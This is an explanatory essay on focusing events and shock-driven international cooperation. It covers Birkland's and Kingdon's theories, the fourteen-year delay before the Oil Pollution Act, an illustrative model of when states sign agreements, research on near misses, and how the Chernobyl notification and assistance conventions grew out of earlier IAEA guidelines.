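# Focusing events and shock-driven bursts of international cooperation

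## What a focusing event is and how states make agreements

A focusing event is a sudden, rare event that causes or threatens harm and that the public and policymakers learn of at nearly the same time. Political scientists use the concept to explain why governments often leave a known problem alone for years and then act on it within months of an oil spill, an earthquake or a plane crash. Relations between states follow a similar pattern. Two conventions on nuclear accidents followed the explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in 1986, a direct line between Washington and Moscow followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and new international standards for banks followed the financial crisis of 2008. After other shocks, governments made speeches but did little else. Most of the theory comes from research on one government, that of the United States, and it needs some adjustment to explain what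 governments do when they answer to no common authority.

### Birkland's definition

The working definition of a focusing event comes from political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), which compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest". Policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously".

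When an event is sudden and everyone hears of it at once, officials and companies with a stake in the existing arrangements have little time to prepare their own account of it. Rarity matters because events that become frequent may stop drawing special attention, as Birkland (2019) notes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper that revises some of his earlier views. Because its harm is concentrated, one airliner crash gets more notice than a larger number of deaths spread over many road accidents. The definition includes possible harm, so events that killed nobody can also qualify.

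The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 fits every part of the definition. The tanker ran aground without warning, the oil fouled a particular stretch of the Alaskan coast, and television showed the whole country blackened birds and beaches while the spill was still spreading. Congress, which had failed for fourteen years to pass a law on cleaning up oil spills, passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

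DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, compared COVID-19 with Birkland's definition of a focusing event and found a clear match only on harm. The disease was rare but arrived slowly. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and the first known community spread in the United States came in late February 2020. The harm was global. American health officials had begun to respond by 7 January, before widespread news coverage began in February and March. Yet the pandemic displaced almost every other issue. Among the disease outbreaks since 1995 that the study compared, COVID-19 had the largest effect on both speeches in Congress and coverage in the *New York Times*, and Congress enacted eleven laws in response by mid-August 2020.

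So an event can draw wide attention without meeting the definition, and scholars still disagree about what to call such a case. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the pandemic as a prime example of a focusing event. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but DeLeo and colleagues themselves make the substantive point that a statistic such as a case count can draw attention as a disaster does if it rises fast enough.

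Birkland also speaks of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. Observers can only judge an event's effect afterwards, and in his own studies Birkland waited two years. This can mislead anyone studying whether shocks cause agreements, since a sample of only the shocks that led to treaties will make it look as if shocks generally lead to treaties. Birkland acknowledges a similar problem in his own field, where researchers tend to choose subjects that are already prone to disasters.

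"Disaster", "near miss" and "warning shot" are looser terms for frightening events, and they mean different things. A disaster has already done grave harm. A near miss could have been a catastrophe but was not. The term "warning shot" comes from debates on artificial intelligence and means an event that shows the danger of far worse harm while leaving people able to respond. The categories overlap, since a disaster in one country can be a warning shot for the rest.

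Near misses are the hardest events to interpret. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania melted part of a reactor's fuel, but it did no visible damage and by most accounts killed no one. The oil industry preferred to keep away from Congress after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but the nuclear industry sent representatives to testify after Three Mile Island. They argued that the accident was a success because the plant's layered safety systems had worked.

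### Kingdon's three streams

Before Birkland defined the term, John Kingdon, also a political scientist, coined it in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He based the book on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in the United States, and he borrowed from the earlier "garbage can" model of how organisations make decisions. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) says that in this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently and combine unpredictably.

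Kingdon sorted this jumble into three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. To get that attention, a condition needs a push from an indicator such as a rising death rate, feedback from an existing programme, or a focusing event. The proposal stream (which Kingdon called the policy stream) holds the solutions that civil servants, academics, lobbyists and legislative staff pass around and revise, often for years. Few survive. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, list the tests Kingdon found a proposal must pass: it has to be technically workable, acceptable to the specialists, affordable, tolerable to the public, and likely to find a receptive politician. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and who is in power.

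Each stream runs at its own pace. Policy changes when the three meet, and Kingdon called the short period in which they can meet a policy window. Most windows close before anyone passes a law. The people who connect the streams are "policy entrepreneurs", who may be elected politicians, officials or campaigners. They spend years on a favoured proposal and then look for a problem to attach it to. The proposal often has to come before the problem, because attention shifts within days or weeks and a workable proposal takes far longer to write.

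The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how a focusing event can lead to the adoption of existing proposals before its causes have been diagnosed. Congress soon passed the USA Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers to gather intelligence and prosecute terrorism. According to Birkland, many of its provisions, perhaps most, had been on the political right's wish list for years. The official commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year later.

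Birkland argues that Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was too broad. It covered crises and disasters, but also symbols that suddenly catch on and policymakers' personal experiences. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, an expensive medical imaging machine that came to stand for rising health costs. Birkland points out that only a crisis or disaster happens at a particular time and place. Activists and lobbyists produce symbols all the time, and a senator's illness may motivate the senator without the public ever hearing of it. Birkland would limit the term to sudden, unexpected, harmful events. This narrower definition is better for studying agreements between states because it gives a date from which to measure what came after.

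Birkland's other complaint is about his own earlier work, which assumed that an event clarifies a problem by exposing its cause. He now doubts this. The hijackers of 2001 brought weapons through airport screening and got through unlocked cockpit doors, but the debate that followed went beyond screening and doors to bomb detection, controls on airport staff and a long list of older worries about aviation. After an event, many people offer explanations at once, each with its own remedy, and the range narrows later as the costs and constitutional limits become clear. Those who want change have to move quickly, because defenders of the status quo can wait until attention fades.

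An event needs what Kingdon called an accompaniment, such as an existing worry, a finished proposal or a second event soon after the first. The transport experts he interviewed in 1979 brought up air accidents after a mid-air collision over San Diego in 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the following year. Two crashes so close together look like a trend rather than bad luck.

### From one government to many

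Researchers have since applied the framework well beyond US federal policymaking. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, review attempts to apply it to international organisations. The streams still apply in these settings, but decisions are made differently.

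A national legislature can pass a law by majority and bind the minority that voted against it, but no such body exists above states. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a proposal needs a favourable politics stream in every country whose participation matters, at roughly the same time. A shock helps because it reaches many governments at once, but they may draw different lessons from it. The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant reopened the debate over nuclear power in the United States and Europe, and countries reached different conclusions.

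States also consent to a treaty in stages, and a shock's effect can wear off at any of them. The first is adoption, when the negotiating states settle the text. They may do so by voting on it, initialling it or signing it, according to the glossary of DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry. The treaty then opens for signature. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes signature as a sign of willingness to continue the process, with a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound, and in many countries the government first needs parliament's approval. The treaty enters into force when it becomes law between the states that have consented, usually once enough of them have done so.

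The gaps between these steps can be long. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, often called the treaty on treaties, sets the rules for them. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* gives its date of signature as 23 May 1969 and its entry into force as 27 January 1980, more than ten years later. By comparison, Birkland looked for the effects of a disaster over two years. The alarm that produced a treaty can easily fade while the treaty is still waiting for ratifications, although the conventions of 1986 show that states can finish in months when they want to.

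Governments can also avoid the procedure. A short memorandum set up the 1963 hotline and took effect on signature. Each country writes the bank standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis into its own rules, without a treaty. These routes are faster, but they depend more on each government's continued goodwill.

### How much an agreement requires

A treaty in force may still change very little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) defined the depth of an agreement as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. For a treaty on tariffs or pollution, depth is the gap between the level the treaty requires and the level that would have existed anyway. Researchers can't observe that second level, so they have to estimate it from the situation at the time of signing or from the trend before it. Downs, Rocke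 and Barsoom admit that either estimate is crude.

Scholars of the "managerial" school noticed that states generally keep their treaties with little or no enforcement. They concluded that breaches mostly come from vague wording, weak administrations or changed circumstances, and that consultation and technical help work better than punishment. Downs and colleagues replied with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any damage. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and in a district that made no cuts. Both counts are equally low, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely sign ones they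 expect to break, so a good record of compliance may show only that the treaties were easy to keep.

The argument has a simple formal core. Suppose two countries agree to cut tariffs, and each would do better in the short run by cheating while the other complies. Let $G$ be the one-off gain from cheating, $B$ the benefit per period of having the treaty rather than no treaty, $n$ the number of periods for which the other side suspends the deal in response, and $\delta$ the weight that a country gives to the next period relative to this one. The treaty holds if

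$$G \le B(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^n).$$

As the tariff cut deepens, $G$ grows faster than $B$, so a deeper treaty needs a longer punishment. In the paper's worked example, both tariffs start at 100 percent and $\delta$ is 0.95. A treaty that cuts them by 5 percent needs a threat of only two periods of punishment, but even a threat to abandon the deal forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, so the trend matters more than the exact numbers.

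This argument concerns treaties that restrain behaviour each side would like to continue, such as protecting its own industries, so it may not apply to every agreement made after a shock. A state has much less to gain by breaking an agreement to warn neighbours of an accident or to keep a telephone line open between two capitals, and such an agreement may hold with no threat behind it. Shallow agreements can also be valuable, since a channel that costs almost nothing to maintain could still prevent a war. Downs and colleagues do not object to easy treaties themselves, only to the belief that harder ones would hold as easily.

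### Attention, a signed text, changed behaviour

People who ask whether a shock "led to" cooperation may mean any of three results. The first is attention, which researchers can measure by counting news stories, speeches or hearings. The second is a signed text, which has a date and a list of signatories. The third is a change in behaviour, where states or firms under their jurisdiction do something they would not otherwise have done.

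A shock can draw attention without changing policy. School shootings in the United States have repeatedly dominated the news and debate in Congress, but DeLeo and colleagues observe that they seldom lead to policy change. A shock can also change policy without anyone learning from it. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster is not evidence of learning, because many such laws just send more money to existing programmes. They put the COVID-19 laws of 2020 in roughly this class because those laws paid for relief and testing but did little to prevent the next pandemic. However, their study ended in the pandemic's first year, so it could not have included slower reforms.

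The third result is the hardest to establish because, as with depth, it requires knowing what states would have done without the agreement, which cannot be observed. A state may comply with every article and still do exactly what it had planned. It may also change course without an international agreement, as Germany did after Fukushima, when it decided within months to close its nuclear plants.

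## How a shock moves a stalled negotiation

Governments can negotiate for years over a problem that all of them acknowledge. Sovereignty is part of the reason, because an agreement may oblige a state to admit foreign inspectors or to put an outside rule above its own law. Governments that share a goal also quarrel over who pays for it. Each side may also doubt that the others will keep their promises, which is reasonable where a state can gain by cheating, as with tariff cuts. The most common obstacle may be that ministers and diplomats have other business, and a subject with no deadline keeps losing priority.

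A shock affects some of these obstacles far more than others. It can put a neglected subject at the top of the agenda within days. It raises the perceived risk, so governments value a deal more even though it requires the same concessions. It makes inaction politically damaging, and it can upset the balance between interest groups. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most events change which issues dominate a policy field, and that groups then often try to widen or contain the issue. But a shock does not make inspections less intrusive or settle who pays, and it can deepen distrust.

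### The Exxon Valdez and a fourteen-year deadlock

The American law on oil spills stalled for similar reasons, though within a single legislature. Congressman Walter Jones, an original sponsor, described the delay in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989), a few months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. His House committee held its first hearings in 1975. It approved a bill in every two-year Congress after that, and the full House passed a bill in five of the next six Congresses. The bills would have set up a fund, usually financed by a small levy on oil, to pay for clean-up and compensate victims when the costs exceeded the spiller's liability or nobody could identify the spiller.

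Few members opposed the idea itself. The House passed its bill by 322 votes to 59 in 1977 and by 288 to 11 in 1980. Members disagreed about pre-emption, meaning whether the federal law would replace the states' own liability laws and clean-up funds. Jones's committee wanted one national system, but the bill the Senate passed in 1986 left state law alone. The disagreement was like a sovereignty dispute between countries, and neither side minded the lack of a federal law enough to give way.

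Earlier spills had not been painful enough to move the negotiation either. The tanker *Argo Merchant* leaked about 8.5 million gallons off Massachusetts in the winter of 1976–77. The *Amoco Cadiz* lost 68 million gallons off Brittany in March 1978, and the Ixtoc I well in the Gulf of Mexico leaked at least 125 million from June 1979. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million, so volume cannot explain why the negotiation moved after that spill and not after the earlier ones.

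Timing and competition from other issues explain some of the earlier failures. The Senate passed a bill nearly seven months after the *Amoco Cadiz* spill, but only ten days of the session remained, too few to reconcile it with the House version. In 1980 the House combined oil spills and toxic waste in one bill. Toxic waste had become urgent after residents of Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York, discovered that they were living on a chemical dump, and negotiators dropped the oil provisions to save the rest. One shock can therefore push another cause off the agenda. The Reagan administration then opposed the oil bill from 1981 until May 1984.

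On 24 March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound. NOAA (2015), the American ocean agency, says that pictures of the oil spill galvanised the nation. Jones noticed that members who had once argued that spills could happen now pointed to Alaska. Spills in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and the Houston Ship Channel followed within months, and Donaldson (1992), in *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, lists them among the events that pushed Congress to act.

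The old dispute over pre-empting state liability laws continued after the spill. In June 1989, Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 for pre-emption. According to *1990*, a history on the website of Alyeska Pipeline, which runs the Alaskan pipeline, each house had passed a bill by November, and the houses then took nine months to reconcile the bills. Pre-emption was one of the last points they settled, and the final act left state laws in place. Jones's side had lost the point it had fought over for fourteen years, yet both houses passed the act unanimously. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990, just under seventeen months after the grounding.

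For *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, Mulkern (2010) interviewed people who had worked on the act or followed it. They recalled that lawmakers in both parties felt pressure from voters and that Bush wanted environmental achievements to show in his re-election campaign. The oil industry's main trade group supported the law, having won a $75 million cap on liability for damages after Bush threatened to veto the act without one. Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* (1990) quotes *Congressional Quarterly*, which called the act possibly the harshest that Congress had ever passed against the domestic energy industry but noted that the industry had limited its costs in significant ways. Bargaining continued after the spill, but the spill had made even a bill with an unwelcome clause better for nearly everyone involved than no bill.

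These are recollections from twenty years later, when Mulkern's interviewees were explaining why the same thing was not happening in 2010. The Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico that April, and by August the Senate had postponed its vote on a bill to lift the 1990 cap. Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, cited fewer striking pictures, higher oil prices and a Republican leadership that saw political gain in opposing the bill. Both spills were major, but inaction carried less political risk after the second.

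### A model of signing

A small model separates the effect of fear from the effect of cost. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a state signs an agreement if

$$p \times L \times e > c,$$

where $p$ is the yearly probability of a disaster as the state perceives it, $L$ is the loss the disaster would cause, $e$ is the share of that loss the agreement would prevent, and $c$ is the yearly cost of the agreement to the state. Let $L$ be 100, $e$ be 0.4 and $c$ be 1. Before the shock the state puts $p$ at 0.01, so the agreement is worth 0.4 a year and the state stays out. A shock raises $p$ to 0.05. The agreement is now worth 2, and the state signs. If the agreement costs 5 a year, the same shock achieves nothing, because $p$ would have to exceed 0.125.

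Fear fades, so the state has a limited time in which to sign. Suppose the extra 0.04 halves every six months. After $t$ months the perceived probability is

$$p(t) = 0.01 + 0.04 \times 2^{-t/6}.$$

With a cost of 1, the state signs only while $p$ is above 0.025. After about 8.5 months, $p$ falls to that level and the policy window closes.

| Perceived probability just after the shock | Yearly cost of the agreement | Time available to sign |
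|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | 2.5 months |
| 0.05 | 1 | 8.5 months |
| 0.09 | 1 | 14.5 months |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 18 months |
| 0.05 | 5 | none |

Doubling the extra fear always adds one half-life, here six months, however frightening the event was at first. Cutting the cost from 1 to 0.6 adds nine and a half months. A negotiator may therefore gain more from a lower-cost text than from a more alarming speech, provided the text still prevents the same share of the loss. A lower-cost text may also be shallower, which would lower $e$ as well.

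Distrust also lowers $e$, because an agreement prevents little if others break it. If doubts about the other parties cut $e$ to 0.2, the agreement is worth 1 just after the shock, the same as the cost, so the state does not sign.

The model leaves out domestic politics. A government may sign because voters would punish it for doing nothing, even if its experts see the same risk as before. Adding a term $s$ for this penalty gives $pLe + s > c$, and the agreement that costs 5 is now signed if $s$ is above 3. The oil spill law looks more like a case of rising $s$ than of rising $p$, because Jones's committee had known for years that tankers run aground. The law took about twice as long as the 8.5 months in the example, but the later spills gave Congress new reasons for alarm, and both houses had voted for a bill by November 1989.

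### How far one event should move an estimate

People who raise their estimate of a rare event's yearly rate from 0.01 to 0.05 are sometimes panicking, but not always. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about such a rate with a Gamma distribution, whose two parameters work like an imaginary record of $a$ events in $b$ years. The estimated rate is $a/b$. One more event adds 1 to $a$, and each further year adds 1 to $b$.

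Someone whose earlier belief was equivalent to having seen one event in 100 years should therefore double their estimate to two in 100 just after a disaster. In the model, that makes the agreement worth 0.8, which is still less than its cost of 1, so a government that updated this way would not sign. It would sign only if opinion shifted more than the evidence justified.

How much one disaster should raise the estimated risk depends on how much evidence the earlier estimate rested on. Ten events in 1,000 years give a rate of one per 100 years, and one more disaster raises it only to 1.1. If people's earlier belief carries only as much weight as a quarter of an event in 25 years, the rate starts at the same level, but one disaster raises it to five per 100 years. A fivefold rise that looks like panic is therefore reasonable if people knew almost nothing about the hazard, but hard to defend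 for a hazard with a long record, such as floods on a well-measured river.

Public fear also fades faster than a careful estimate of the risk. After ten quiet years, the doubled estimate is two events in 110 years, or about 0.018 per year, so most of the increase remains. Fear with a six-month half-life has almost vanished by then. In the example, fear is higher than the doubled estimate warrants for about a year, then lower for many years.

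In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher found that purchases of flood insurance in the United States jump in the year after a large regional flood, then fall steadily back to their earlier level. Purchases also rose, at about a third of the rate, in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with those that had. He concluded that the pattern fits people who update their beliefs about flood risk sensibly but forget past floods or know little about them. Insurance is a private purchase, so the finding applies only loosely to governments.

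### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of fading public interest in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He argued that many domestic problems pass through five stages. In the first, specialists worry about the problem but the public takes little notice. In the second, often after a dramatic event, the public becomes alarmed and is confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people realise how much money a solution would take and how much the groups that benefit from the current situation would have to sacrifice. In the fourth, people become discouraged or bored, and their interest declines as another issue enters its second stage. In the fifth, the problem gets only occasional attention, although agencies and programmes created during the excitement often survive.

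The third stage matters most for the model, because the perceived cost rises while the fear is falling. If the yearly cost the state perceives rises from 1 to 1.5, the 8.5 months shrink to just over three. A government that spends the first months working out what an agreement involves may no longer want one by the time it finishes.

Attention may also peak lower than it used to. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* used Google searches to track public interest in 18 hurricanes over a year: six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower for the storms during and after the pandemic. Six storms per period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in strength and where they land, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. The study's explanation is that misinformation, polarisation and the volume of information have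 dulled people's response. If that is right, newer shocks will leave less time to act. In the example, halving the initial jump in attention cuts the window from 8.5 months to 2.5.

### Near misses that reassure

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have spent years showing that people often take near misses as reassurance, even though a warning that hurts nobody ought to be the most useful kind of shock. In the first study in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated a manager whose space project had escaped failure by luck much like one whose project had simply gone well.

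The same researchers, with Peter Madsen, described a starker result in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011). Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather, knowing there was a 40 percent chance that its wheels would fail. Three-quarters of those who had learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of those without that information. The first group was more comfortable with the same odds.

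*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found similar results for hurricanes. One set of participants chose how much flood insurance to buy, and another decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Participants with a past near miss bought less insurance, in some cases none, and were less willing to evacuate than those without one. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that the professional risk analysts among the participants showed the same tendency as the members of the public.

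How people interpret the event makes a large difference. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions than the first group. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, and she thinks they change how bad people expect a disaster to be more than how likely they think it is. On this view, a resilient near miss lowers $L$ in the signing model. If a shock raises $p$ to 0.05 but a lucky escape convinces officials that the loss would be 40 instead of 100, the agreement is worth 0.8 and the state does not sign.

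Even a frightening account of a near miss may achieve little. *Interpreting near misses*, published by AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, notes that people told of a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people told of no near miss. If so, good communication removes false comfort without adding caution.

Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices, and findings from real life are mixed. Dillon herself cites research on people in South Carolina who evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state. The wasted trip played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews earlier work in which some farmers became more careful after a close call and others took more risks. It also cites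 evidence that the caution can weaken with time.

Nobody ran these experiments on governments, but the experts' results give little reason to think that officials would respond differently. Governments also hear from groups that want them to feel safe. After Three Mile Island, for example, the nuclear industry had an interest in presenting the accident as evidence of resilience, and argued that the safety systems had worked. Birkland found that the accident had less concrete results than the *Exxon Valdez* spill because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics were already highly polarised.

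### Blame and secrecy

A shock can also leave states further apart. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, two weeks before the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were due to meet in Paris to discuss, among other things, a ban on nuclear tests. The US government claimed the aircraft was a weather plane that had strayed off course. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody. In Paris he demanded an apology, President Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed.

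Blame makes an agreement harder to sign. Concessions to a state that the public holds responsible look like a reward, while the accused state may fear that accepting new duties will look like a confession or invite claims for compensation. Suppose the shock raises $p$ to 0.05 as before, and anger also raises $c$ from 1 to 3. The agreement is now worth 2 and falls short by 1. Before the shock it fell short by only 0.6, so the state is further from signing even though it is five times as worried.

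Secrecy hinders negotiation by creating distrust. When something goes wrong in a country, its government may want to hide a military secret, an official's mistake or the scale of the damage. Other governments then cannot tell what happened, or whether a proposed remedy would have prevented it, so they put a lower value on $e$. They ask for inspections and records, which the accused government least wants to give, as the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 showed. Negotiators can avoid some of this by writing duties that apply to future accidents without assigning responsibility for the last one.

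## Chernobyl and the value of a draft written in advance

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments wrote two agreements of that kind in five months. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a state to warn others when radioactive material from its facilities may reach them. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets the terms on which states send each other experts and equipment. Neither assigns blame for Chernobyl. Alarm explains part of the speed, but it also helped that experts from many of the same countries had already written voluntary guidelines on both subjects.

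### Six months from explosion to treaty

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across much of Europe. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and two days later workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it, according to a survey of past shocks on the policy blog The Option Space.

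Governments took the matter to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, a UN-linked organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Australia began pressing for new agreements in early May. On 14 May Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international system for the safe development of nuclear power, and the next day the Austrian chancellor proposed conventions on notification and assistance. On 21 May, 25 days after the explosion, the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to have government experts draft both.

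Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains the drafts they approved and a detailed record of their last session. Soviet specialists then explained the accident to foreign colleagues at a review meeting from 25 to 29 August.

The IAEA's General Conference, which includes every member state, opened a special session on 24 September. Its rules required the session within 90 days of the Board's request. It opened slightly late, so the delegates first suspended the rule, as the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987) shows. On 26 September the 94 delegations present adopted both conventions by consensus, and 50 countries signed the same day, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). About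 60 had signed by the time Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, addressed the UN General Assembly later that autumn.

The drafters made it easy for the conventions to enter into force. Each needed the consent of only three states, and a signature counted as consent unless the state made it subject to ratification. Argentina's expert saw the low number as a worrying sign of the interests behind the text. Three states consented to the notification convention on the first day, and it entered into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). That was 184 days after the explosion, which is within even the 8.5-month window of the invented example above.

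### Why Three Mile Island produced guidelines and no treaty

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to no treaty, although the IAEA already existed and both superpowers belonged to it. The accident frightened people, and around 140,000 left the area, but the plant released very little radiation and no other country was harmed. The Option Space describes how foreign governments gathered information, sent observers and reviewed their own emergency plans and operator training. The United States reformed its own regulator. The IAEA reassessed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending teams of outside experts to review plants when governments invited them.

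The blog's explanation is that the accident exposed failures the Americans could repair at home and did not show that an international framework was missing. The second half of this claim is overstated. Austria told the IAEA's General Conference in 1979 that the agency needed to give more attention to the effects of nuclear plants across borders. The United States proposed a convention in 1981, but its expert recalled in 1986 that other countries had not been ready for one until a few months earlier. Officials knew about the gap, but no government had yet suffered because of it.

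The Board chose a weaker, non-binding instrument. In 1982 it authorised work on model rules, and a group of experts met in April 1983 to write the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (INFCIRC/310, 1984). A second group, from 19 states including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in May 1984 and wrote the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321, 1985). States could copy these provisions into agreements with their neighbours, and could also adopt the assistance terms on the spot during an emergency.

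The Soviet Union had therefore helped write rules for reporting nuclear accidents less than two years before it failed to report the Chernobyl accident. When journalists asked Blix what difference the new convention would have made in April, he answered, "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation."

Three Mile Island also led to a model for the companies that run nuclear plants. The American industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979 to inspect its members' plants and compare their performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world founded a similar association.

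### What the experts kept and what they changed

IAEA staff prepared working drafts of both agreements, and Australia's expert called the drafts invaluable. The Los Angeles Times reported that the guidelines served as the basis of the notification convention, and the wording supports this. In 1984 the experts had recommended that states report a release of radioactive material that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance", a phrase that also appears in Article 1 of the convention. The guidelines and the convention also have closely matching lists of the information a state should provide.

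| Subject | Notification guidelines (1985) | Notification convention (1986) |
|---|---|---|
| When to report | When a release might cross a border and could matter for safety; in practice, when a plant alerts outside authorities and its emergency zone extends into a neighbouring state | The same general test, without the practical one |
| Whom to tell | Neighbours that have made an arrangement | Every state that may be affected, and the IAEA |
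| What to tell | The facility, the nature and time of the accident, the release, the weather, measurements, protective steps | Nearly the same list, plus the assumed or known cause |
| Contact points | Open 24 hours a day, with frequent tests | Open continuously, with no duty to test |
| Confidentiality | Recipients should protect all the information | Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gives it in confidence |
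| Joint planning | Shared emergency plans and exercises | Optional arrangements between states |

Apart from legal force, the biggest change was in who receives a warning. The guidelines concerned neighbours with a nuclear plant near their border. Forsmark is more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl, far beyond any emergency planning zone, so the practical test in the guidelines would not have required warning Sweden. Dropping that test made sense, but the experts did not replace it with anything as concrete.

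They also left out most of the guidelines' advice on preparation, which recommended that neighbours test their communication lines, hold joint exercises, agree on a language and plan for evacuation across the border. Iran's expert tried to add a mention of advance planning to the article on arrangements between states, arguing that a warning is only useful to people who already know what to do with it. He offered to delete the word "emergency" to satisfy critics, but the American expert still objected, and Iran withdrew the proposal. Argentina's expert complained that the convention did not say what affected countries could do with the information they received.

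The assistance convention follows its model more closely. Both texts leave overall control of the operation with the requesting state and protect helpers from most legal claims. The guidelines assumed that the recipient would pay, but the convention lets a state offer free help and requires it to consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear plants. The convention also lists the immunities of foreign personnel, including immunity from arrest and taxation, but allows states to opt out of these and of the rules on legal claims. A state that receives a request must reply promptly, but it does not have to help.

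Some delegates found this arrangement one-sided. Argentina's expert compared the text to a commercial service contract, because the stricken country would be liable for damage its helpers caused. Luxembourg, a small country near a large nuclear plant across its border, objected that a state could cause an accident, send help to a neighbour it had contaminated, and then ask to be paid for that help.

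### The dispute over nuclear weapons

The guidelines dealt with nuclear facilities, so the negotiators had no prepared answer to whether the duty to warn should also cover nuclear weapons. They spent much of the four weeks on this question. On 11 August a group that included India, Japan, Iran and France proposed a text covering nuclear accidents from any source. Most delegations favoured a wide scope, and according to Australia's expert, three of the five states with nuclear weapons did too. The United States was one of the two that did not.

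The American expert argued that weapons accidents were too small a hazard to need detailed rules, and cited national security. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report. He added that a warning need not reveal secrets, because other countries only wanted to know that an accident had happened so they could protect people.

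Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose any reference to weapons, explicit or implied. The chairman, a Dutch ambassador named van Gorkom, then consulted the main parties and proposed one more sentence. It became Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not cover. Washington accepted this, which the expert called a major concession.

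Several delegates said they had agreed reluctantly. India's expert thought the draft had "congenital defects", and Japan's hoped states would treat the new article as a genuine legal obligation. At the special session in September, all five nuclear powers pledged to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour. *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2017), a reprint of the conventions with notes by the lawyer Paul Szasz, describes these statements as voluntary.

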